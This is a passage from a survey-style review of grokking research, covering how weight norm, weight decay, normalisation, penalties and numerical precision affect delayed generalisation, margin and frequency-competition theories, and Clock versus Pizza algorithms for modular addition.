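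The efficiency account of Varma and colleagues suggests why a network with a fixed weight norm would still generalise. The network cannot lower its training loss by making all its weights larger, only by using the same norm more efficiently, so a circuit that produces larger logits for its norm would still have an advantage. Truong and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they do not explain the value of the exponent.

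### Where the clamp stops working

Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them to a standard size. If an experimenter doubles the weights just before such a layer, the layer largely cancels the change. The total weight norm is then a poor guide to what the network computes.

Truong and colleagues trained a one-layer attention model with and without normalisation. With normalisation, the total norm at grokking varied considerably with the amount of training data. Only the norm of the output weights, which come after the last normalisation layer, stayed about the same. Clamping any single block of weights, including the output weights, changed the delay by at most about a factor of two.

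Without normalisation, the norm mattered even more than in the main network. The median time to generalise rose about a hundredfold, from 718 steps at 0.85 of the usual norm to 73,966 at 1.15. The exponential pattern therefore carried over to a different design, but with an exponent of about 15, twice that of the main network. Most large language models have normalisation layers, so this result is hard to apply to them.

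The result also weakened on sparse parity, the kind of task that Pearce and colleagues used, in which only a few digits in a string matter. The networks still grokked at a norm determined by weight decay, but that norm now also changed with the amount of training data, and holding the norm high had the same effect as using less weight decay. Truong and colleagues hypothesise that parity has many generalising solutions with different norms, while modular addition has essentially one.

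### Varying depth, activation and weight decay

Researchers who compare grokking across networks often change several settings at once, which makes it hard to isolate the role of the norm. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* varied depth, type of network, activation function and weight decay on addition modulo 97, using 20% of the pairs for training. An activation function is the rule a neuron applies to its total input. ReLU turns negative totals into zero, and GELU is a smoother version.

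The abstract reports that four-layer networks consistently failed to grok, but depth was not what stopped them. At one setting, none of the five runs with GELU generalised, but these networks had not fitted their training examples either. At another setting, with wider layers, a higher learning rate and less weight decay, all five runs grokked.

Weight decay was useful only in a narrow range. With a weight decay of 0.00001, the wider four-layer network memorised its training examples but did not generalise within 400,000 steps. The average delay was 220,000 steps at 0.0001 and 25,000 at 0.001. At 0.002, the network could no longer fit its training examples. The useful values for a transformer trained with AdamW were thousands of times larger, so a weight decay value is hard to interpret without knowing the optimiser.

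The study also recorded the norm at grokking in one run of each of six configurations. Five of the networks had the same width, and their typical weight size was between 0.016 and 0.025 when they generalised. A ReLU network took 180,000 steps to generalise and a GELU network took 26,000, though their weights were almost the same size when they did. The paper concludes that the activation function affects how fast the norm reaches a threshold but not the threshold itself.

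The comparison exaggerates the difference in speed because the GELU network also had twice as much weight decay. With equal weight decay, the GELU network took 54,000 steps, which reduces the gap from 6.9-fold to about 3.3-fold. More importantly, the norm was free to change in these runs. A shared norm at grokking could mean that the norm has to reach a threshold, or only that training usually brings similar networks to similar norms by the time they generalise. The clamp experiment supports the second explanation, at least for networks without normalisation.

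### Generalising while the norm rises

Grokking does not always need weight decay or a falling weight norm. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) give a counterexample in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. They trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23, using 90% of the pairs, plain gradient descent, a squared-error loss and no weight decay. The network fitted its training examples first and generalised later, and its norm increased during training.

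Kumar and colleagues explain grokking by how much the responses of a network's neurons have to change. If an experimenter multiplies a network's output by a large constant, tiny adjustments to the weights have big effects on the output, so the network can fit its training examples while its weights hardly move. Its neurons keep responding to inputs much as they did before training, when the weights were random. Researchers call this lazy training, as opposed to rich training, in which the neurons' responses change to suit the task. On this account, a network groks when it fits its training examples lazily and only later develops responses that work on unseen ones.

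This also gives a different explanation for the *Omnigrok* results, because large starting weights make a network lazy too. In a two-layer network, doubling the starting weights has roughly the same effect as multiplying the output by four. Kumar and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on handwritten digits, keeping the enlarged starting weights but reducing the multiplier on the output. The delay shrank and then disappeared. Reducing the multiplier also removed the delay in the modulo 113 transformer, trained with AdamW and cross-entropy. The starting norm seems to matter because it changes how lazily the network trains, and an experimenter can change that without changing the norm.

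Grokking requires two conditions besides lazy training. The network's random starting responses must suit the task badly, or the network would generalise without changing them. The training set must also be large enough for a general solution, but not so large that training and test loss fall together. Kumar and colleagues allow that weight decay may still speed up grokking, possibly by pushing the network out of lazy training.

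Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, set out to make the norm rise on purpose. He used the digit task from *Omnigrok*, with 1,000 training images and starting weights eight times the usual size, and changed the loss to

L′ = L − δ · (sum of the squared weights)

The minus sign rewards a larger norm. With δ set to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, the network still generalised late, and its norm kept increasing as it did.

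Golechha's listed settings include a weight decay of 0.01, so the new term outweighed the decay instead of replacing it. The study therefore doesn't show grokking without weight decay, though Truong and colleagues cite it for that on both digits and film reviews. The norm fell on film reviews, as it had for Liu and colleagues, but the run on digits shows that grokking can happen without a falling norm. That run doesn't justify Golechha's broader conclusion that weight norms play no causal role, because a network that generalises at a high norm might have generalised sooner at a lower one.

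Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) give the third example of a rising norm in *When Data Falls Short*. They trained one transformer to add and subtract modulo 113 until it grokked, then used it as the teacher for a second transformer, which did the same modulo 107. This student learned partly by matching the teacher's output probabilities, a method called distillation. It generalised even with no weight decay, and its norm rose throughout training. It could also learn from only 20% of the pairs, which in their experiments was too few for a network to generalise without a teacher.

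Singh and colleagues say that this rules out weight decay and a falling norm as primary explanations of grokking. But the student was learning from a network that had already learned a general rule for a closely related task. When they trained on 30% of the pairs without a teacher, only the network with weight decay grokked within 15,000 steps. With 20% of the pairs and a teacher, weight decay still improved the final accuracy. So the experiment shows that a teacher can partly replace weight decay, but it is much weaker evidence about how a network learns the rule by itself.

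Other networks also seem to grok only under certain training conditions. *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025), which uses a standard physics model of interacting magnets, reports no grokking with default starting weights and no weight decay. The successful runs differed in both respects, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

### Replacing weight decay with other penalties

Small weights are only one kind of simplicity that a training rule can favour. Tikeng Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, compared three penalties on a network that added modulo 97. The first was the usual penalty on the squares of the weights. The second was a penalty on their absolute values, which favours sparse weights, where many are zero. The third favours low-rank blocks of weights, in which a few patterns of connections account for the whole block.

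All three produced grokking. With the sparsity penalty, the ordinary weight norm rose after the network memorised its examples, and the network still generalised. Lin and Wang's network also grokked under a sparsity penalty, so the modulo 113 transformer's failure to grok was probably due to its design or settings.

Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues also prove a general result: under some technical conditions on the loss at the start, training has two stages. The network first fits its examples while its weights stay near their starting values. By then the slope of the training loss is small, so the penalty has more influence on the weights. Each step then moves them by an amount proportional to the learning rate times the strength of the penalty. The delay is therefore inversely proportional to that product, and halving the strength of a weak penalty roughly doubles it. When the penalty is on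 squared weights, this matches the dependence on weight decay that Liu and colleagues found.

The theorem predicts when the weights will come to satisfy the penalty, but this late change improves performance on unseen examples only if a general solution has the property that the penalty rewards. In one of the paper's examples, the network has to recover a list of numbers that are mostly zero from a limited set of measurements. A penalty on absolute values leads to the right list. With weight decay alone, the error also changes suddenly late in training, but the network does not generalise, even though it is simpler by the measure of weight norm.

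### Could weight decay be preventing rounding errors?

Weight decay may also help for a reason unrelated to simplicity. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) looks at errors in the computer's arithmetic. According to Singh and colleagues, who used a loss function from that paper, weight decay mainly reduces these errors.

The problem arises because cross-entropy keeps pushing the logits up, while computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, once the correct answer's logit exceeds a wrong answer's by about 17, the wrong answer's exponential is too small to change the softmax sum. If this happens for every wrong answer, the computed probability of the correct answer is exactly 1 and the loss is exactly 0, although the true loss is slightly higher. This rounding removes some of the information that training depends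 on. Weight decay makes this less likely by keeping the logits smaller.

The replacement loss, StableMax, avoids exponentials. It turns a positive logit x into x + 1 and a negative one into 1/(1 − x), then divides by the sum as usual. For two candidates with logits of 17 and 0, this gives 18 and 1, so the wrong answer still gets about 5% of the probability. Singh and colleagues report that their networks grokked after about 6,000 steps with StableMax, compared with around 10,000 or more in earlier work with the usual loss.

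Whenever a network trained without weight decay fails to generalise, the reason may be either that it needed pressure toward small weights or that rounding spoiled the training signal. Switching off weight decay can't distinguish between the two, so an experimenter would also need to repeat the run with higher precision or a loss like StableMax. But rounding can't be the full explanation for networks trained with squared error, such as the one Kumar and colleagues used for addition modulo 23, because that loss involves no exponentials.

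### When the norm matters

Grokking does not require a falling weight norm, because networks have generalised late with a fixed norm and with a rising one, on modular addition and on images. It does not require weight decay either, although many networks do not generalise without it in the time experimenters allow. But the clamp experiment is good evidence that the norm can control when a network generalises, at least in small networks without normalisation layers.

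These findings are easier to reconcile if the norm matters because it affects the size of the network's output. Truong and colleagues changed that size by holding the weights at different norms, while Kumar and colleagues used a multiplier and left the starting weights alone. Both methods could lengthen or shorten the delay. This explanation would also fit the total norm's loss of influence in networks with normalisation layers, but it is still a conjecture. A more direct test would be to hold the norm at 1.3 times its usual value, reduce the multiplier on the output, and see whether the extra delay goes away.

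The output's size cannot explain which solution the network ends up with, though. Something has to favour a general solution over a memorised one, and depending on the experiment, that could be weight decay, another penalty, a teacher's answers, or any remaining slope in the training loss. This matters more than the timing for whether simplicity makes networks readable, because the solution a network reaches under a sparsity penalty may not look like the one it reaches under weight decay.

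### Did anyone read the networks?

Most of these experiments measured only accuracy, loss and norm. Liu and colleagues did not reverse-engineer their networks for images, reviews or molecules. They also did not report whether the modulo 113 transformer still used Fourier multiplication when they held its norm down and removed the delay. That comparison would have been useful because the ordinary network's algorithm is known.

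In freely trained networks, Truong and colleagues also measured how strongly the embedding was concentrated on a few frequencies, and found that the concentration rose while the norm was falling. They describe this only as a match in timing. They report no analysis of the circuits in the clamped networks, so we don't know whether a network that generalised at 1.3 times the usual norm had as tidy a circuit as one that generalised at 0.85 times.

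*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* has the most relevant measurements. In one run of each type, the five strongest frequencies held 98.5% of the embedding's Fourier energy in a transformer, 74.7% in a GELU network and 75.6% in a ReLU network. The ReLU network took about three times as long to generalise as the GELU network, but their embeddings were about equally concentrated. The transformer's figure needs some caution because one of its five frequencies is zero, which is a constant offset rather than a wave. A concentrated embedding supports only the first step of the algorithm. The paper does not test the steps that combine the waves or score the answers, and it leaves analysis of the learned mechanism to future work.

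The networks with rising norms are the ones we would most like to read, because they would show whether a general solution stays legible without pressure toward small weights. Singh and colleagues report no such analysis of their students, so we don't know whether a student that learned from a modulo 113 teacher had the waves it would need to fit modulus 107. In their main experiments on addition modulo 23, Kumar and colleagues track accuracy, loss and norm. They say the results agree with earlier work by Andrey Gromov, who had constructed explicit solutions to modular arithmetic, so these networks are plausibly readable too. They do look inside a network trained on a different task, where the right answer depends on a single direction in the input. Its weights lined up with that direction as test loss fell, but the researchers had chosen the direction themselves, so they knew what to look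 for.

Golechha proposes three measures of what changes inside a network as it generalises: how many neurons are nearly inactive, how the weight sizes are distributed, and how much the output changes when a random 10% of the weights in a layer are set to zero. He calls the last one "approximate local circuit complexity", but it measures how well the network tolerates losing weights. A network could score well on all three without anyone knowing what algorithm it uses.

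For the sparsity and low-rank penalties, the main curves on modular addition show accuracy and several norms, which are not enough to determine whether the networks had only a few key frequencies. The dropout runs by Nanda and colleagues are a reason not to assume they did, because those networks also grokked without weight decay but had much less concentrated embeddings.

The clamp would be a good way to test whether a smaller norm makes a network more readable. Researchers could hold copies of one network at several norms, wait until each had generalised, and compare how well a few waves explained its logits. Truong and colleagues saved the embeddings during their runs, which would be enough to start by examining the first step of the algorithm.

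## Theory: why small weights favour a Fourier solution in modular arithmetic

Changing the norm can change when a network generalises, but that does not explain why small weights should favour sines and cosines over other correct solutions. Researchers have derived parts of an explanation. No single derivation covers the whole training of the transformer that adds modulo 113, so the assumptions behind each one matter.

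### What it costs to memorise

Varma and colleagues argue that weight decay favours the more efficient circuit, meaning the one that produces larger logits from the same weight norm. They argue that which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of training data, because only the memorising circuit needs a larger weight norm as the data grow.

This table uses invented numbers to illustrate the argument. In it, a generalising circuit needs a squared norm of 400 to give correct answers a logit of 10, and a memorising circuit needs a squared norm of 0.5 per example to do the same.

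| Training examples | Cost of memorising | Cost of generalising |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 400 |
| 800 | 400 | 400 |
| 3,000 | 1,500 | 400 |

Here the two circuits have equal weight penalties at 800 examples, which Varma and colleagues would call the critical dataset size. Weight decay favours memorising below this size, so the network should not grok, and favours the rule above it. The strength of weight decay should not change the critical size, because doubling it doubles the penalty on both circuits.

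The most efficient circuit, the one with the smallest norm for a given output, may not take over completely. Varma and colleagues calculate the split for an idealised case in which all circuits give the same logits on the training examples. Let P be a circuit's norm at a standard output, and suppose that multiplying its weights by c multiplies its output by c^κ. If κ is 2 or more, loss is lowest when the most efficient circuit produces all the output. If κ is below 2, loss is lowest when each circuit's share of the output is proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)). Their toy simulation used κ = 1.2, with a norm of 1 for the generalising circuit and 2 for the memorising one. The exponent is then −3, so the generalising circuit supplies eight times as much of the output as the memorising one.

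Varma and colleagues tested the theory on one-layer transformers that add modulo 113. To measure the weight norm needed for memorising alone, they trained networks on random answers, which leave no rule to learn. To measure the norm needed for generalising, they trained networks on large shares of the addition table and checked that more than 95% of the size of the logits came from the Fourier waves. For a given logit size, the norm of the memorising networks rose with the number of examples, while the norm of the generalising networks stayed level. Results varied a lot between random starting weights, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones. Varma and colleagues suspect that some sets of key frequencies need a smaller norm than others.

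The efficiency account also makes the more surprising prediction that a network can lose a rule it has already learned. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table until they answered everything correctly, then continued training on only a small subset. When the subset was small enough, the networks still answered the pairs in it perfectly but got almost none of the others right. This loss, which they call ungrokking, set in sharply below a threshold subset size that was almost the same at every strength of weight decay. They also found ungrokking on many other arithmetic and rearrangement tasks, although on a few of them the threshold did depend on weight decay. This is good evidence for the efficiency account, since a theory in which training only needs time to discover the rule does not explain why a network would lose it.

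Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, so a network might settle on a mixture of both. Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training examples, at least six ended with middling accuracy on unseen pairs. One network, trained on 12% of the table, reached about 55% after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. Its weight norm then dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 100%. Nanda and colleagues had seen no generalisation within 40,000 epochs on 10% or 20% of the table, but some of those runs may have generalised with more training.

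But the critical size depends on the network's starting point. Networks that started from random weights reached about 70% accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples, while networks that had already learned the rule stayed at that level with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that their concept of a critical size is oversimplified, because the course of training affects which circuits a network learns. They also acknowledge that the theory relies on weight decay, and suggest that some other bias in training takes its place when networks grok without it.

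The argument applies to any rule that a network can implement with smaller weights than a list of answers would need, even if the rule doesn't involve sines or cosines and people can't read it. The researchers could identify the generalising circuit only because Nanda and colleagues had already found the sine and cosine waves. They did not understand how the network memorised, so they counted whatever the waves did not explain as memorisation.

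### Drifting toward smaller weights

The efficiency argument mostly concerns where training ends up. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, describe how weight decay can take it there. They study an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps:

dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw

Here w stands for the weights, F is the training loss and λ is the strength of weight decay. When λ is very small, training provably has a fast phase and a slow one. In the fast phase, the weights follow almost the same path as they would without weight decay, until they reach a connected set of solutions that fit the training data. In the slow phase, which takes a time of about 1/λ, weight decay moves the weights along this set toward a smaller norm. It can't move them off the set because the training loss would rise and push them back.

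A network with two weights can show both phases. Suppose it fits the training data whenever its weights add up to 2, and training starts at (4, 0). The fast phase takes the shortest route to the line of solutions and arrives at (3, −1), where the norm is 3.16. The slow phase then moves along the line toward (1, 1), where the norm is 1.41. With λ = 0.001, covering half of that distance takes about 690 units of time. This drift improves the answers on unseen examples if the rule behind the data has weights 1 and 1, but makes them worse if the rule has weights 3 and −1, which the network had already reached at the end of the fast phase.

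Boursier and colleagues state that their theorem does not imply any improvement in test loss. It also does not guarantee the smallest possible norm, because the weights approach points where no small move along the set would reduce the norm to first order, and such a point may be only a local minimum. The theorem does not address readability.

Sometimes the drift does uncover a tidy structure. In one experiment, a model was trained on half the entries of a 20 × 20 table that combined three underlying patterns. The model could use up to ten patterns, and it soon fitted the visible entries but used too many. During the slow phase all but three faded, and those three approached the true ones. This happened because the model stored the table as a product of two blocks of weights, and a small sum of squares of those weights favours a product with few patterns. Pearce and colleagues' network for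 addition modulo 67 also needed weights in product form to generalise, so what a small norm favours depends partly on how the network is built.

The theorem does not cover the modulo 113 transformer. It requires a smooth loss, which rules out ReLU neurons (those that set negative totals to zero). It also requires the weights to converge without weight decay, but under cross-entropy, larger logits keep lowering the loss on examples the network already gets right. Boursier and colleagues did observe the same two phases experimentally, though without a proof, in a small ReLU network trained on squared error.

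*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) cites an earlier result about classification networks with large starting weights and little weight decay. These networks first reach a lazy solution, then switch to one with the largest possible margin after a time of order (1/λ)·log α, where α is the scale of the starting weights. The logarithm also appears in the formula Liu and colleagues used for how long weight decay takes to shrink a norm.

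*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* derives a similar logarithmic formula from the norms before and after generalisation. An algorithm based on the formula predicted the delay with an average error of about 35%, accurate enough to help plan a training run. But the derivation assumes that the network behaves almost like a linear function of its weights near a fitting solution, and that the frequencies of the final solution are known. The paper also presents a proof that no delay can occur unless the generalising solution has the smaller norm. This is hard to reconcile with the modulo 23 network of He and colleagues, whose test loss fell sharply while its norm was still rising.

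### Why the largest margin uses waves

The margin on one example is the correct answer's logit minus the largest logit among the wrong answers. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1, and the first answer is correct, the margin is 2. A network's margin is its smallest margin on any example, after rescaling its weights to a norm of 1. Without the rescaling, a network could increase its margin just by enlarging its weights.

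Wei and colleagues showed in 2019 that, for a broad class of networks trained with cross-entropy and a penalty on the weight norm (weight decay), the weights with the lowest total loss approach the largest possible margin as the penalty shrinks toward zero. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) worked out the largest-margin solution for addition modulo a prime p.

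Their network has one layer of neurons. Each neuron has a weight u(a) for every possible first number, v(b) for every second number and w(c) for every answer. It adds this amount to the logit for c:

(u(a) + v(b))² · w(c)

The theorem uses an unusual norm, computed by cubing the ordinary norm of each neuron's weights, adding the cubes and taking the cube root. It also requires at least 4(p − 1) neurons, which is 448 for addition modulo 113, and a training set that contains the entire addition table.

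Multiplying out the square gives u(a)² + v(b)² + 2·u(a)·v(b). Averaged over the table, the two squares do nothing to favour the right answer, because each depends on only one of the numbers. That leaves the product. After a Fourier transform, a neuron's average contribution to the gap between right and wrong answers is

2 / ((p − 1)p²) · Σ û(j) · v̂(j) · ŵ(−j)

where the sum runs over the nonzero frequencies j, and û(j) gives the strength and phase of frequency j in u. Waves of different frequencies cancel in the average, so a frequency helps only if it is present in all three sets of weights.

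The norm limits the sum of the squared strengths, but each frequency contributes the product of its three strengths, so spreading a neuron over several frequencies reduces its total contribution. Suppose the squared strengths can add up to at most 3. A neuron with one frequency can have a strength of 1 in each of u, v and w, which gives a product of 1. With two equal frequencies, each strength falls to 0.71 and each product to 0.35, for a total of 0.71. With n equal frequencies, the total is 1/√n. The best neuron therefore uses one frequency, with its phases set so that the wave peaks at a + b.

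The whole network needs more than one frequency to separate the right answer from wrong answers that score almost as high. Morwani and colleagues prove that a network with the largest margin uses all (p − 1)/2 frequencies. If the waves at these frequencies have equal weight, they add up to (p − 1)/2 for the right answer and −1/2 for every wrong one. For modulo 7, these totals are 3.00 and −0.50, as in the earlier table.

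A network can get every answer right without using a Fourier solution. Morwani and colleagues construct one that works as a lookup table, with two neurons for each pair of numbers, or 25,538 for modulo 113. Its weights contain every frequency equally, so a Fourier transform doesn't single out any of them. Their formula for the largest possible margin is √(2/27) / (√p·(p − 1)). For modulo 113, this is about 7.6 times the lookup table's margin at the same norm, even after the most favourable rescaling of the table's weights. The margin in this network grows with the cube of the norm, so the lookup table would need nearly twice the norm to match it. This is an exact example of the kind of efficiency gap that Varma and colleagues measured.

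This result also comes closest, among these derivations, to getting readable weights from a small norm, but its conditions are restrictive. The network trains on the full table, so there are no unseen pairs and grokking cannot occur. The theorem describes the best possible solution but does not show that training will find it.

In experiments on addition modulo 71, networks that matched the theorem's design came close to the predicted margin, and almost every neuron had a single frequency. With ordinary weight decay and neurons that set negative totals to zero, the strongest frequency typically accounted for about 90% of a neuron's Fourier power. In both cases the neurons were spread almost evenly over the available frequencies, whereas the modulo 113 transformer used only five of its 56. The theorem therefore helps explain why that transformer's neurons each specialise in one frequency,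 but not why the network as a whole uses so few.

### Frequencies in competition

A 2026 study by He and colleagues examines how waves emerge during training in networks where every neuron begins with a weak, random mixture of all the frequencies. A frequency's growth rate depends on how well its phases match in the input and output weights, and it rises as the frequency gets stronger, so a small head start can decide which frequency dominates. The researchers call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine the winner. Their proof covers the early part of training on the full table, for networks with small starting weights and neurons that square their input.

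Weight decay adds a threshold to this competition, according to Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*. In the simplest case, a frequency has the same strength r in a neuron's two sets of input weights and in its output weights, and its phases already match. Their equations then reduce to

dr/dt = C·r² − λ·r

where C is a constant that depends on the data and the activation function. The frequency grows if r is above λ/C and shrinks if it is below. To take made-up numbers, let C be 1 and λ be 0.05, and start three frequencies at 0.10, 0.08 and 0.04. By time 13, the strongest has grown to about 1.18 and the next to 0.18, while the weakest, which started below the threshold of 0.05, has shrunk to 0.034. The equation would let the winner grow without limit, but it only holds while the weights are small.

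The example also suggests how weight decay can prune frequencies while the total norm rises, as it did in the modulo 23 network, because one component can grow by more than the others shrink. However, that network was trained on 75% of the table, and the pruning happened at a stage of training that neither group's proof covers. He and colleagues based their description of the stages of grokking on measurements of that network.

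To test the threshold, Wang and colleagues trained a 2,000-neuron network on 80% of the modulo 113 table, after replacing a tenth of the training answers with random ones. The outcome depended on weight decay.

| Weight decay | Correct training answers | Random training answers | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | learned | learned | failed |
| 0.0001 | learned | learned | nearly all right |
| 0.0005 | learned | ignored | mostly right |
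| 0.001 | training failed | training failed | training failed |

They report that weight decay shrank most neurons almost to zero, while the few that grew were concentrated on single frequencies. This fits the threshold account, and so does the failure at the highest setting, where no frequency may be strong enough to survive. At 0.0001, the network had learned the rule but had also stored the false answers, so anyone who described only the waves would have missed part of what it did.

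He and colleagues begin by writing the weights as sums of waves, which assumes that waves are the right description, whereas Wang and colleagues derive the waves from the training examples. For a fixed a, the answer is always b shifted by a places. Shifting a wave around the circle by any amount changes its phase but keeps its frequency. Waves are therefore a natural basis for the task, and in this basis the equations for small weights separate, so each frequency evolves almost independently.

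This approach can predict structure before anyone looks at a trained network. Wang and colleagues applied it to XOR, which compares two numbers in binary and puts a 1 wherever their digits differ. For the numbers from 0 to 63, the derivation gives the Hadamard basis instead of sines and cosines. Its patterns use only two values, equal in size and opposite in sign. When they trained a network on XOR, it developed neurons with these patterns.

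Both groups found that the activation function has to supply a product of waves, which a square can do but a linear function cannot. When He and colleagues replaced a trained network's activation function with the absolute value or the square, the network still got every answer right. With the cube or a linear function, its accuracy fell to about 4%, the same as guessing for modulo 23.

The simplified equations for small weights seem to be a reasonable guide to the early competition between frequencies. In a small test with modulus 7, about half of the 50 neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations had correctly predicted that frequency for 93% of them. Wang and colleagues do not claim that the approximation holds throughout training.

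### What the derivations take from the task

These accounts may be compatible. According to *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026), surveys of the field emphasise that several mechanisms can coexist across different losses, network designs and training settings. However, the efficiency argument and the drift theorem apply to many tasks because they do not predict any particular structure. The derivations that predict waves depend on a special property of modular addition: shifting either input shifts the answer by the same amount.

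Researchers knew about that symmetry before they trained the networks. Morwani and colleagues use it when they treat every cell of the table alike, and Wang and colleagues use it to find a basis that suits every shift at once. Both groups extend their methods to other tasks, but these also have exact mathematical rules chosen in advance.

To see how much this knowledge matters, suppose we randomly rename the numbers from 0 to 112 in both the questions and the answers. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so training works exactly as before, and the final weights have the same norm and margin. But if we list the weights in the order of the new names, they look like noise, and an ordinary Fourier transform no longer shows a few key frequencies.

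A reader who suspected that the table was addition with the numbers reordered could recover the original order and find the waves again. Other readers would have an accurate network with small weights and little idea of how it worked. Weight decay could favour the same solution for the original and reordered tables, but the reader would still have to work out the order of the numbers.

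## Repeated training and closer checks on modular addition

When Nanda and colleagues retrained the modulo 113 transformer from four other sets of starting weights, the key frequencies changed but the algorithm did not. These five networks were a small sample, and all had the same design. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many more networks, with varied designs, to test whether the same task always leads to the same algorithm.

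Their networks added modulo 59. They trained each network on 80% of the 3,481 pairs for 20,000 epochs, using AdamW with a weight decay of 2, twice the value used for the modulo 113 network. They kept only the networks that got every held-out pair right, which was most of them. They chose such a large training share to speed up learning, which means many of these networks may not have grokked. The results are therefore evidence about which solutions networks reach and whether people can read them, rather than about the delay before generalization.

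They mainly varied attention, through a setting they call the attention rate. At rate 1, the network has full, learned attention. At rate 0, every position gets the same fixed share, so attention can only add up the information about a and b. Rates in between mix the two. (*Modular addition without black-boxes* reverses the meanings of 0 and 1.) The setting matters because the Clock algorithm has to multiply waves, and learned attention is one of the places where a transformer can multiply them.

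### Averaging two points on a circle

With constant attention, networks usually settled on a different method, which Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza algorithm. It has four steps.

1. Place a and b on a circle, as the Clock algorithm does.
2. Take the point halfway between them on a straight line. This point lies inside the circle.
3. Find the direction of that point from the centre and double its angle.
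4. Score each candidate answer by how close its angle is to the doubled one.

On a twelve-hour clock face, the point halfway between 9 and 11 lies in the direction of 10. Doubling 10 gives 20, the sum of 9 and 11, which is 8 on the clock. The point halfway between 1 and 9 lies in the direction of 11, although half their sum is 5. Doubling either 11 or 5 gives 10 on the clock, which is the sum of 1 and 9. All pairs with the same sum on the clock have their halfway points on one line through the centre, and these lines divide the disc into slices like a pizza.

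Averaging needs only addition. For the doubling, a network can use the approximation

|cos(t)| − |sin(t)| ≈ cos(2t)

which is never off by more than 0.17. Two neurons that turn negative totals into zero can produce an absolute value between them, one handling the positive totals and the other the negative ones. The Pizza algorithm therefore never has to multiply two waves.

Its weakness is pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The halfway point between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock face, which has no direction. The same is true of 2 and 8, so the network can't tell 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. The two algorithms' logits show the difference, with w again standing for the angle of one unit at a given frequency:

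Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the distance from the centre to the point halfway between the two numbers. It is 0.87 for 9 and 11, 0.5 for 1 and 9, and 0 for 1 and 7. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is 59, but at frequency 1 the factor is less than 0.03 for two numbers 29 apart.

Networks reduce this problem by using several circles, because pairs that are opposite at one frequency usually aren't at another. In the constant-attention network that Zhong and colleagues studied most closely, a single circle got 32.8% of pairs right, and the first three together got 91.4%. In a comparable network with full attention, the first three circles together got every pair right.

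The constant-attention network also had three extra circles, each at twice the frequency of a main one. Doubling every number on a clock face moves 1 to 2 and 7 to 14, which is the same position as 2, so two numbers that were opposite each other now coincide. Without these extra circles, the finished network was still right on 99.7% of pairs. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the extra circles form early to make up for the weak pairs and are later pruned by weight decay.

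### Telling the algorithms apart

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to classify networks automatically. To compute the first, gradient symmetricity, they found the direction in which changing the embedding of a would raise a given logit fastest, did the same for b, and took the cosine of the angle between the two directions, averaged over many cases. A Pizza network first adds the two embeddings, so the directions are the same and the average is close to 1.

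Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's logit varies among input pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to how much it varies over all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference explains nearly all the variation, as the Pizza formula predicts. Zhong and colleagues associate values up to 0.4 with Pizza and higher values with Clock.

| Measure | Constant attention | Full attention |
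|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

In a more detailed test, the researchers reduced the constant-attention network's embedding to one circle and compared the network's logits with each formula. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in all the logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

The full-attention network matches the Clock less closely. Under the ideal Clock formula, the angle between the two directions equals the angle between a and b on the circle, so gradient symmetricity should average zero over all pairs. The measured value of 33% suggests that this network was doing something besides Clock arithmetic.

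As the attention rate rose, networks switched from Pizza to Clock at a fairly sharp boundary. Wider networks needed a higher attention rate to switch. After several tries, the researchers found a Pizza network with full attention and a width of 1,024. They think some networks near the boundary use Pizza on some circles and Clock on others. In one full-attention network, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded.

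All of these runs used the same weight decay, so it cannot explain why some networks learned one algorithm and some the other. How efficient a solution is seems to depend on which operations a network can do easily. Someone who knew only the task and the strength of weight decay could have guessed that the network would use waves, but not how it would combine them.

### Accurate networks without circles

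The labels Clock and Pizza apply to networks whose embeddings form circles, and most of the networks failed the test for circular embeddings. Among networks with perfect validation accuracy, 34.31% of those with one layer had circular embeddings, compared with 9.95% of those with two layers, 11.55% with three and 6.08% with four.

The test behind these figures is very strict, so they are weaker evidence against readability than they seem. It uses principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the embedding varies most, ranked by how much it varies along each. For each of the first four, the researchers found the share of its variation that belongs to its strongest frequency, and counted a network as circular if the four shares averaged at least 99.5%. If three components are perfect waves and the fourth has 3% of its variation at other frequencies, the average is 99.25% and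 the network fails.

An embedding made only of clean waves can fail too. If waves at two frequencies are equally strong, the principal components have no unique directions, and the calculation may return equal mixtures of the two that score about 50%. A Fourier transform of the same embedding would still show two sharp frequencies, so the low score would come from using principal components as the basis.

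Zhong and colleagues found odd shapes, such as lines and looping three-dimensional curves, in the networks they set aside, and left these shapes for later study. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) attribute the strange curves to plotting components with different frequencies together. They checked each component's frequency and found that two components at the same frequency trace a circle when plotted against each other, while two at different frequencies trace a loop.

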